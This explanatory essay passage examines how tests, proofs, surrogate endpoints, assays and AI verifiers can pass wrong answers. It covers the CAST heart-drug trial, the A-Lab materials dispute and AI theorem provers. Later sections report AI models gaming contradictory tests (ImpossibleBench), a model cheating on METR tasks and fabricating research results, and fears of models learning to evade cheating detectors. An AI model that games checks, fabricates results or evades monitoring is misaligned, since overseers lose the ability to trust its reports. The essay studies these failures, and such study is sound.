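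Test suites can accept wrong patches or reject correct ones, and adding tests can't fix both errors. Wu and colleagues point out that a longer suite can only reject more of the same patches, and some of the newly rejected ones may be correct. They describe a benchmark called SWEPatchTest that measures how hard it is to avoid both errors. It has 619 tasks, each with a pool of good and bad patches, and AI systems have to write the tests. In the best configuration, the tests failed on the old code and passed on the developers' fix for 59% of the tasks. They also accepted every good patch and rejected every bad one for only 9% of the tasks. These results still depend on the original benchmarks' tests, which were used to determine which patches counted as good.

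### Proving that a program is correct

A proof can cover every input, which no finite test suite can do. In formal verification, programmers write a specification of what a program should do and prove that the code meets it, and a computer checks the proof. The probability $(1-e)^n$ no longer matters, but the specification may still be too weak, and the proof may rely on false assumptions about the surrounding software.

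Suppose the contract for a sorting program (the conditions its output must meet) requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The contract must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. If an AI model writes both the program and the contract and leaves out the second condition, a proof checker will accept a valid proof that a useless program meets the contract.

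*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. The team spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the protocols that coordinate the computers and found none. Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications.

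A bug in Chapar shows how a correct proof can fail to protect users. Chapar's proofs of causal consistency are meant to ensure that nobody sees an effect without being able to see its cause. The proofs assume a reliable network, but the servers exchange updates over UDP, which can deliver the same packet twice. In Fonseca and colleagues' test, one client stores a message, and a second client reads it and stores a reply. The network then redelivers an older update, which overwrites the message. A third client can now read the reply but not the message it answers.

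IronFleet's specification didn't guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once if the network duplicates it, so a server could add 1 to a counter twice after a single request and still meet the specification. Two of the bugs in IronFleet's verification tools were worse in principle, because they could cause the tools to report an incorrect program as verified.

The proofs were still worth having. Fonseca and colleagues also examined known bugs in mature systems without proofs and found many in the protocols, where the verified systems had none. Most of the 16 bugs they found in the verified systems were in a few hundred lines of code at the edges of the verified part. Ordinary testing works well there, and the testing toolkit they built detects 13 of the 16.

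## When does an assay measure something other than the property of interest?

A software test at least runs the program people will use, whereas a laboratory check usually measures something other than the property of interest, because that property takes years to show up or is too small to see. Somebody picks a proxy for the property, an instrument measures the proxy, and a threshold turns the reading into a pass or a fail.

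| | Property | Proxy | Reading | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drug | patients live longer | fewer extra heartbeats | heart recording | at least 80% fewer |
| Drug screen | compound acts on a target enzyme | less of the enzyme's product | light from a small well | signal falls by half, say |
| Materials laboratory | a new compound exists | crystal structure matches a prediction | X-ray pattern | over half the sample |

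Any of these links between the measurement and the property of interest can fail. A drug can suppress extra heartbeats and still shorten lives. A compound can reduce an assay's light signal without affecting the enzyme, and a sample can pass a test even when almost half of it is another substance.

### How do you know what a test measures?

Psychologists had to face this problem early because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. They call such attributes, postulated to explain behaviour, constructs. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct its users say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained what evidence could support a claim of construct validity.

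In their main example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if you only want to predict sweaty palms. But if you claim that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Suppose X also correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by people who know the students, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class, career aims or values. Ambition should be related to those last three, so the critic's explanation now looks weak.

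Correlations can put bounds on how much of the variation in test scores reflects the construct. Suppose you define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least $0.40^2$, or 16%, of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity is $0.60^2$, or 36%. These bounds put the share between 36% and 84%, a wide range for a test that people might use to select students.

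Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects a construct to observations and to other constructs. If a test doesn't relate to another measurement as the network predicts, the test, the other measurement or the theory could be wrong. If the predictions succeed, users can keep their interpretation of the test, but the construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'". People also have to agree on the construct before they can agree on the test. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid can convince the first that it isn't.

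The network can even lead people to replace the standard they started with. People first trusted thermometers because the mercury rose when things felt hot. Thermometers then turned out to be more consistent than touch (samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading), and the kinetic theory of heat explained why. Today, if a thermometer reading conflicts with how hot something feels, we believe the thermometer.

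### The drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. People with many of them are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing them prevented deaths.

The trial began with a stage in which patients knew what they were taking. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a website that summarises medical studies, this stage identified the patients in whom a drug suppressed the arrhythmia by 80–90%. The investigators then randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo, so every participant in the main comparison had already passed the proxy check.

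Two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, account for the famous result. The investigators gave encainide to 432 patients and its placebo to 425, and flecainide to 323 and its placebo to 318. They stopped both comparisons in 1989 because too many treated patients were dying. The final report came out in 1991, with a mean follow-up of 10 months:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
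|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) called the difference in total deaths highly significant. The death rates were 8.3% and 3.5%, which is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs increased the very outcome they were supposed to prevent: deaths from arrhythmia were about 2.6 times as common with them as with placebo. (The preliminary figure was 3.6 times, as Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, reported. Early results that are alarming enough to stop a trial often shrink later.)

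Only the deaths revealed the problem. Fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and non-lethal runs of fast heartbeats were about as common in one group as in the other, and the investigators could not explain how the drugs killed people. A trial that had counted extra heartbeats instead of deaths would have reported that both drugs were effective, because they did suppress extra heartbeats. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) warns against using either drug in patients like these, even though both may suppress the arrhythmia at first. The third drug, moricizine, went on to a second trial, whose investigators tried to enrol patients at higher risk of serious arrhythmias, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992).

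### When can a surrogate replace the outcome?

Clinical trial researchers call a proxy of this kind a surrogate endpoint. Under the strict definition proposed in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989), a variable is a surrogate only if testing whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome.

To turn this into something researchers can check, let $x$ be the treatment and $S(t)$ the history of the surrogate up to time $t$. Let $\lambda(t)$ be the rate at which the true outcome, such as death, occurs at time $t$ among patients who have not yet had it. Prentice has two main conditions:

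$$\text{(1)}\quad \lambda(t\mid S(t),x)=\lambda(t\mid S(t))\qquad\qquad\text{(2)}\quad \lambda(t\mid S(t))\neq\lambda(t)$$

Condition (2) requires the surrogate to predict the outcome, which is the correlation people usually cite. Condition (1) is much more demanding. It requires that once you know how a patient's surrogate has behaved, knowing which treatment the patient received does not improve your estimate of their risk of the outcome.

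The death rate under a treatment is the average of $\lambda(t\mid S(t),x)$ over the patients who receive it. Under (1), the treatment can change this average only by changing the surrogate, so a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has no effect on deaths. Under (2), a change in the surrogate normally changes the death rate. Prentice has to exclude one exception, in which a treatment changes the surrogate in ways whose effects on the death rate exactly cancel out.

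An invented example shows why correlation isn't enough. Suppose that 4% of patients die if their extra heartbeats stop and 10% die if they don't. A drug raises the share of patients whose extra beats stop from 20% to 90%. If condition (1) holds, deaths fall from

$$0.2\times4\%+0.8\times10\%=8.8\%\qquad\text{to}\qquad 0.9\times4\%+0.1\times10\%=4.6\%.$$

Now suppose the drug is also toxic and adds 6 percentage points to the risk of death for everyone who takes it. Deaths rise to 10.6%, so the drug does more harm than good. Yet in both groups, the risk of death is still 6 points lower for patients whose extra beats stop than for the others. The surrogate predicts death just as well as before, and anyone who relied on the prediction would approve the drug.

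Prentice's breast cancer example shows how hard condition (1) can be to meet. Researchers comparing screening programmes would like to count advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. If they define "advanced" too narrowly, some women will still die of cancers outside the definition, and screening may change how many do. Too broad a definition will include cancers that are more curable when screening finds them.

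A variable can be a good surrogate for one treatment and useless for another. Prentice thought that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but was unlikely to do so for drugs that lower cholesterol. This is the main difference from mathematics, where a single derivation of the intended theorem from the formal statement is good for every future proof of that statement. The link between a surrogate and an outcome is an empirical claim about particular treatments in particular patients, and it may not hold for the next drug. To check condition (1) for that drug, researchers need the data on the true outcome that they hoped to avoid collecting.

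### Surrogates in drug approval

Regulators accept surrogates anyway, because patients with serious diseases can't always wait. According to *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant full approval based on a surrogate known to predict clinical benefit, and accelerated approval based on one "reasonably likely" to predict it. The FDA has granted accelerated approval to more than 300 drugs, including 9 of the 55 new drugs it approved in 2023.

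For cancer drugs, a common surrogate is progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Companies that get accelerated approval have to run further trials, but *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* notes that long delays are common. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* reports that the results of these trials sometimes fail to confirm a survival benefit or even contradict it. One review cited in *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* found improved survival after approval for only 14% of the cancer drugs that regulators had approved on surrogates. The other 86% may still work, because a trial can be too small or too short to detect a benefit, and patients in the control group often switch to the new drug later.

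A poor result on a well-supported surrogate would worry me less than the 14%. The larger problem is that the evidence supporting a surrogate is often missing.

*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined cancer appraisals by NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. The appraisals gave a measure of association with the final outcome for only 6 of 37 surrogate endpoints, and 3 of those 6 came from a single appraisal.

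That appraisal illustrates how people confuse the two conditions. One of its surrogates was pathological complete response, meaning that no cancer is left in the tissue surgeons remove. Patients with a complete response had about half the death rate of patients without one (a hazard ratio of 0.49). This supports condition (2), but the patients who responded may have been healthier to begin with. It doesn't establish that a drug that produces more complete responses will save more lives, which would require randomised trials that measure both response and survival.

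The same appraisal reported a correlation of 0.819 between median event-free survival and median overall survival, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 0.92. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care treats a surrogate as highly reliable if the lower end of this interval is at least 0.85, and as invalid if the upper end is at most 0.70. This interval meets neither condition, so the surrogate's reliability is uncertain despite the seemingly high correlation. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* adds that researchers should validate a surrogate separately for each class of drug and each line of treatment.

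### Hits that come from the assay itself

In drug screening, the reading often fails to reflect the proxy it is meant to measure. A laboratory may test hundreds of thousands of compounds to find ones that block a target enzyme. It can't observe the enzyme directly, so it measures light from a reaction that depends on the enzyme. Compounds can change the light in several ways without affecting the enzyme.

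Some compounds clump into particles in water. Enzyme molecules stick to the particles and stop working, so the compound appears to be an inhibitor. Chemists can detect these compounds by repeating the test with a little detergent, which breaks up the particles. If the inhibition disappears, it probably came from clumping. They can also test the compound on an enzyme unlike the target, because a compound that clumps would appear to inhibit many unrelated enzymes too.

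Other compounds fluoresce, meaning they absorb light of one colour and emit another. If a brighter well counts as a success, a fluorescent compound can pass because it glows. If a dimmer well counts as a success, a real inhibitor's glow can hide its effect and cause a false rejection. The usual counter-screen is to measure the compound without the enzyme, or to repeat the assay with a dye of a different colour.

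Tests on living cells often use a reporter, such as luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. Biologists attach the luciferase gene to the control region of the gene they want to study, so that the cell glows when that region is active. A compound that blocks luciferase makes the cell go dark, as if it had switched the gene off. Some inhibitors also protect luciferase from being broken down, so it accumulates and can make the cell brighter than an untreated one. To catch both effects, biologists test the compound on purified luciferase, use a different reporter, or measure the gene's own product.

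Even a rare kind of interference can produce false hits that far outnumber the real ones. Suppose a laboratory screens 100,000 compounds, of which 100 block the target and 1,000 interfere with the assay. If the assay detects 80 of the blockers and all the interfering compounds, only 80 of its 1,080 hits (7%) are real. Repeating the same assay won't help, because a compound that interferes by glowing will do so again. If a counter-screen then removes 95% of the interfering compounds and 10% of the real hits, 72 real hits and 50 false ones remain, so 59% are real. Like the extra correlations for test X, the counter-screen helps because the rival explanations predict different results for it.

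### Did the A-Lab make new materials?

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described its first 17 days of work. The lab tried to make compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Machine learning models proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products. The original paper claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

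The identification relied on X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so each structure gives a pattern of peaks. In Rietveld refinement, software adjusts a model of the structure until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. The A-Lab counted a synthesis as a success if the target made up more than half of the sample.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. They found at least one problem in 35 of the 36 syntheses that they counted as claimed full successes:

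| Problem | Syntheses affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The model fits the measured pattern very badly | 18 |
| The structure in the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows the predicted arrangement of atoms, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common problem is that an ordered version of a known disordered compound can look like a new material. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two elements share a set of positions at random. The standard calculations must place a whole atom at each position, so the database of predictions contains only ordered structures.

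One target, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how to tell the difference. The predicted ordered structure should produce an extra peak at about 21.1°, and the measured pattern doesn't have it. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide are known to mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the mixture's atoms changes almost in a straight line from one to the other. The spacing is 4.2140 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide, 4.1718 for nickel oxide and 4.2031 for the A-Lab's sample, so the share of nickel should be about

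$$\frac{4.2140-4.2031}{4.2140-4.1718}\approx0.26 .$$

This is almost exactly the one in four the formula requires. The robots had made the right mixture of elements, but it was a disordered one that chemists have studied for years.

For other targets, X-rays can't show whether the claimed material was made. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ have nearly identical patterns. A good fit is therefore no evidence for the ordered version over the disordered one, which was already known. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material should first try to explain the pattern with known compounds. Their re-analysis is limited because they had to recover the measurements from published graphs, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive.

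Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, first replied in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he agreed that a human could do a better refinement but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. A formal correction followed in January 2026, according to Helix, a science magazine at Northwestern University. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant "new to the prediction platform", not necessarily new to science. They re-analysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. They now claim 36 successes from 57 targets, with four more inconclusive, and have removed one compound that was in the training data by mistake.

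The two sides are partly answering different questions. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partially disordered version of it. The Mg₃NiO₄ sample can pass by that standard even if Leeman and colleagues are right that it isn't new. The correction gives up the claim that made the paper famous and defends a narrower one, that the system usually identified what it had made. The critics dispute part of that claim too, attributing several patterns to mixtures of other known compounds. The threshold is also generous. Chemists normally want a nearly pure sample before they announce a new material, partly because they can't reliably measure the composition of one ingredient in a mixture.

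A similar problem has since affected MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures. Its developers reported that it had predicted a new compound, TaCr₂O₆, and that they had made a disordered version. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, found that the structure matches a tantalum chromium oxide first reported in 1971 and included in MatterGen's reference data. The two structures look different, but rotating one by 90° aligns their atoms to within the uncertainty of the measurements.

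The known compound has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, while the prediction had twice as much chromium as tantalum, so they may not be the same. When Juelsholt refitted the published X-ray data, the sample came out at 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, closer to the known compound than to the prediction. The developers' fit had assumed that the atoms don't vibrate, which is impossible and can distort the estimated composition. Juelsholt says his figure may also be wrong, because the developers didn't describe their instrument in enough detail. Even a sample with exactly the predicted composition would only be another mixture in a known series.

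### Scores for predicted molecules and cells

Predictions that never reach a laboratory have proxies as well. Docking programs predict how a small molecule sits inside a protein. A common test compares the predicted position of each atom with its position in a crystal structure, and passes the prediction if the root-mean-square distance is below 2 ångströms. Averaging can hide an impossible atom. If a molecule has 25 atoms, of which 24 are off by 0.5 ångströms and one is off by 5, the score is

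$$\sqrt{\frac{24\times0.5^2+5^2}{25}}\approx1.1,$$

which is a comfortable pass. But the stray atom might overlap with the protein, or be attached by a bond several times too long. A chemist who used the prediction to design a drug would be starting from a shape that can't exist. Separate checks for bond lengths, flat rings and overlapping atoms catch this, much as a counter-screen does.

Models that predict how cells respond to a drug or a disabled gene have a different weakness. Their output is the activity of thousands of genes, and a natural score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity across those genes. But some genes are always far more active than others, and most treatments change this only slightly. Suppose the changes vary a tenth as much from gene to gene as the normal levels do, and are unrelated to them. A "model" that always predicts no change at all then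 scores

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.1^2}}\approx0.995 .$$

Scoring only the changes removes this advantage, but a model can still benefit from predicting the average response, because many treatments produce some of the same changes, for instance by stressing the cell. If the shared part of the response varies across genes as much as the part specific to each treatment, and the two are unrelated, predicting the average response every time scores $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. A large neural network that scores 0.72 on the same data may have learned almost nothing about what any particular treatment does.

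## Why does searching hard against a fixed check let wrong answers through?

A flawed check does limited damage when people apply it to a few candidates they already have reason to believe in. AI systems now make thousands of attempts and keep only those that pass. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers came from about 4,000 attempted problems. Selection on that scale can turn a small share of wrong specifications into a large share of wrong results.

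### How a 3% error rate becomes 76%

Suppose a share $r$ of specifications is wrong and easy to satisfy, and a solver passes all of those. It solves each correctly specified problem with probability $p$. The share of passing outputs that answer the wrong question is then

$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)\,p}.$$

With 1,000 problems and $r=3\%$, this gives:

| Chance of solving a correctly specified problem | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Wrong share of passes |
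|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.7 | 30 | 76% |
| 10% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 50% | 485 | 30 | 6% |

In every row, 30 of the solver's wrong answers pass the check. The solver finds few right answers to hard problems, so wrong answers make up a larger share of those that pass. That share is highest for the open problems that people most want solved.

This example is illustrative and doesn't estimate anyone's error rate. It assumes that the solver always solves the easy wrong statements, and that all the other statements are faithful and equally hard. The 3% is the share of weakened statements in the *Formal Conjectures* audit, which had a plausible range of 1% to 8%. At $p=1\%$, that range puts the wrong share between 50% and 90%. For open yes-or-no problems, $r$ should also include statements that are too strong and easy to disprove.

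*Formal Conjectures* reports that when the maintainers inspect what automated provers have found, they mostly find misformalizations. This fits the formula: with $r=3\%$, you would expect mostly misformalizations whenever $p$ is below about 3%. In early low-budget runs, three systems solved none of a frozen set of 100 open problems. Thirteen of the 100 now have formal proofs, after larger runs and work by the community, so $p$ depends on the effort spent. Provers tend to solve the easy wrong statements first, which is a good reason for the maintainers' rule that someone must inspect every result on an open conjecture by hand.

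In a larger search, described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that pairs language models with the Lean compiler, on all 353 Erdős statements then in the collection. It solved nine (2.5%), and experts then confirmed that each of the nine Lean statements was faithful to the original problem. If 3% of the 353 statements had been unfaithful and easy to prove, the search would have produced about 11 spurious proofs alongside the nine real ones.

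The team also had Gemini, Google's language model, translate 492 open questions about integer sequences into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the system had to prove that the formal definition produced the right first few terms. Human reviewers then judged 44 proofs to be correctly formalized and new. Both totals count only proofs that passed human review, so they don't show how many others answered the wrong question.

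The first reading of at least two Erdős problems was wrong. Erdős 125 asks whether a set of sums has positive density. Each sum adds a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. AlphaProof Nexus first settled this for natural density, the limit of the share of numbers up to $N$ that are in the set. That limit may not exist, so refuting "positive natural density" could show only that the share has no limit. The wording now specifies lower density, the lowest level that the share keeps returning to. The system also settled this version, proving that the lower density is zero. Similarly, Moalla and colleagues list eight targets from the same collection that their system proved, two of them only after the team had corrected the statements.

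### 63 correct solutions, 13 to the intended problem

The clearest count comes from a study that didn't use a proof assistant. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini, on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website still listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language, and its built-in AI verifier judged 212 of the responses potentially correct. Mathematicians found 12 of these ambiguous and graded the other 200:

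| Verdict | Responses |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

So 50 of the 63 correct solutions (79%) answered a different question from the one asked. A perfect proof checker would have removed the 137 flawed responses and left all 50. A formal statement has to fix one meaning for each term, so a reader can at least see which meaning the solver used. Feng and colleagues' conclusion that formal verification can't help with misread questions is therefore slightly too strong.

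That would have been useful here, because most of the 50 came from terms with more than one valid meaning. The website explains its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia, so it confused strong with weak completeness, for example. Better prompts would probably have lowered the 79%. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left something out.

The wrong problem wasn't always easy. A version of Erdős 75 asks for a graph that needs $\aleph_1$ colours, but in which any $n$ vertices include at least some fixed fraction of $n$ with no edges between them. The vertices of Aletheia's graph are the pairs $(x,y)$ with $x<y$ from a very large ordered set, and an edge joins $(x,y)$ to $(y,z)$. If each element of the ordered set is put in group A or group B at random, a given pair has $x$ in A and $y$ in B with probability $\tfrac14$. So for any $n$ pairs, some split of the elements gives at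 least $n/4$ pairs with $x$ in A and $y$ in B. No edge joins two of these pairs, because their shared element would have to be in both groups.

Feng and colleagues had to repair one step by assuming the continuum hypothesis, and the argument then works. But the graph has far more than $\aleph_1$ vertices, and the intended problem allows only $\aleph_1$. Erdős omitted that condition in a 1995 paper, and the website copied his statement accurately.

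Even among the 13 meaningful solutions, eight were already in the literature. The team once counted nine new autonomous solutions but cut this to five as experts found earlier work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* now credits the study with four.

### Trying again until something passes

Selection also happens within a single problem. Suppose each attempt is right with probability $c$ and wrong but accepted with probability $f$, and the check rejects everything else. The solver keeps trying and stops at its first pass. Among $n$ permitted attempts, the chance of ending with a right answer is

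$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-c-f)^{k-1}c=\frac{c}{c+f}\,\bigl(1-(1-c-f)^n\bigr),$$

and the chance of ending with a wrong one is the same expression with $f$ in place of the $c$ on top. The share of passes that are right is therefore $c/(c+f)$, however many attempts the solver makes. With $c=1\%$ and $f=0.5\%$:

| Attempts allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 98.5% |
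| 100 | 52% | 26% | 22% |
| 300 | 66% | 33% | 1% |

In every row, a third of the answers that pass the check are wrong. But the chance of ending up with a wrong answer rises from 0.5% to 33% as the number of attempts grows, because a solver with few attempts usually reports nothing.

More attempts can also lower the share of passes that are right across a set of problems. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of being right on half the problems and no chance on the rest, and $f$ is 0.1% for all of them. After one attempt at each problem, about 99% of the passes are right. After 1,000 attempts at each, the solver has solved nearly all the easy problems, but wrong answers have passed for 63% of the impossible ones, so only 61% of its passes are right.

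These formulas assume independent attempts, which is reasonable for a noisy assay or a program that passes its tests by luck. They don't apply to an unfaithful Lean statement, because every accepted proof of it proves the wrong thing, no matter how many attempts are made.

### When the solver aims at the check

So far the solver has ignored how the check works, as the program-repair system GenProg nearly did with its random edits. When developers train a model to pass the check, or tell it to, $c$ and $f$ no longer stay fixed. Rewarding passes reinforces both right answers and the wrong answers that the check accepts. $f$ can grow faster than $c$, because the same shortcut can earn rewards on many tasks, while the right answer to one problem may not help with the next.

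Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four variants.

In the regressional variant, a high score is partly luck. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both following a bell curve with the same spread. On average, half of the top scorer's lead over the average score is then error, so picking the top scorer still improves quality, but by only half of that lead.

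The other variants can be worse. In the extremal variant, the measure and the goal agree in ordinary cases but differ in edge cases, as in Green's problem 58, where the Lean statement failed at $N=1$. A long search is likely to reach such cases even if no mathematician would think of trying them. In the causal variant, changing the measure doesn't change the goal, as with the heart drugs that suppressed extra beats. The adversarial variant requires an agent with a reason to exploit the measure, such as a solver that can write part of its own specification.

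AlphaProof Nexus had a Goodhart problem in its own search. Lean only accepts or rejects a finished proof, so the team used a second language model to rank unfinished drafts by how promising they looked, and the search favoured those with high ratings. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the top-rated drafts for unsolved problems and found that many left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the theorem. Instructions not to do this had no effect. Other drafts relied on results "from the literature" that did not exist. None of these drafts could count as a proof, because each still contained `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

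### How often models exploit tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures directly how models exploit tests. It altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the task description, for instance by changing one expected answer from 2 to 3. Under the standard instructions, each model had to follow the description, and to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. Any pass therefore meant that the model had violated the description to satisfy the tests.

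GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong answer, it passed 2.9%. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% under the loosest instructions to 1% under the strictest. Another OpenAI model, o3, still passed 33% under the strictest. The loosest instructions told the models to pass all the tests, so part of the 92% may come from GPT-5 following a bad instruction.

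Giving models feedback also had an effect. When they could resubmit after a failure, their average score on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their pass rate on the contradictory ones rose from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated exploitation, as you would expect if a model needs to see a check to exploit it, but it also lowered scores on ordinary tasks.

The problem has persisted since those 2025 models. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting it as success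 gives more than 270 hours, but eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that METR doesn't consider its test reliable for time horizons that long.

The 24-fold gap probably exaggerates how often the model cheated. METR's longest tasks take people about a day, so 270 hours is an extrapolation, and a few more successes on long tasks could change that estimate a lot. But OpenAI also found the behaviour. R&D World quotes the company's documentation as acknowledging that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

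METR can count only the cheating it detects. It says it could become more worried if a future model showed far less cheating, because the model might have learned to evade detection. A detector is another fixed check, so training a model against it rewards the cheating it misses.

### Solvers that report the fault

A strong system can also help expose a bad specification. Ben Green's problem 57 asks whether two families of functions on a group are the same. AlphaProof Nexus solved it for real-valued functions, which led Green to explain that he had meant complex-valued ones. In the same project, numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample to the complex version on the integers modulo 3, and the system proved that it works.

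Zhong and colleagues found that some models will report a faulty task if they can easily flag it for human attention and stop. On tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss on ordinary tasks. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The two OpenAI models could therefore be kept from much of their exploitation of the tests without better tests or more capable models. *Formal Conjectures* treats spotting a flawed statement as a valuable sign of reasoning, although it does not count toward a score based only on accepted proofs.

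Faults in research specifications are often harder to notice than these planted contradictions. A weakened theorem can be consistent, and a solver can detect the problem only if it correctly identifies what the author meant, which Aletheia often failed to do. Even a high reporting rate may leave many wrong answers among the passes. If a solver flagged five of every six wrong specifications, matching GPT-5's improvement, the share of passes that are wrong at $r=3\%$ and $p=1\%$ would fall from 76% to 34%.

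## What can be established from the output alone?

Most people who read about an AI result never see the search behind it. They get a proof, a program or a report of an experiment, and how much they can check depends on which it is. A Lean proof contains all the evidence for its validity, so anyone with a large enough computer can check it again. A program doesn't come with evidence that it is correct, but anyone can run it on inputs that the original tests missed. A laboratory report only describes evidence, and a reader who doesn't have the sample and the instrument can't repeat the measurement from the text.

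### When the checker is at fault

Proof checkers are software and have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, in a function that extracts part of a text string. If you asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire original string. You could therefore prove both that the result was empty and that it wasn't, and from that contradiction you could prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

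The trick relies on a command called `native_decide`, not on a flaw in the kernel. The command makes Lean trust its compiler, and Lean records this as an extra axiom. Anyone who listed the axioms behind this "proof" in Lean would have seen four instead of the usual three. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and finished the repair within five days.

A fault in the kernel is worse because the list of axioms can look normal. Lean has had such faults too, so the Lean and Mathlib communities relied on several independent checkers for the Riemann Hypothesis. Extra checkers can't help with a faulty specification, such as the wrong exponent in the lemma about $L_n$.

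### Can a machine check that a statement is faithful?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that this is impossible even in principle. They draw on an old dispute about proving programs correct. In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that a theorem becomes reliable because people read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it, and that proofs about programs never go through this process because they are too long and tedious for anyone to read. Fetzer's sharper objection, made in 1988, was that a formal proof relates formal objects to each other, so it can't establish that one of them matches something outside the formal system, such as the behaviour of a physical machine.

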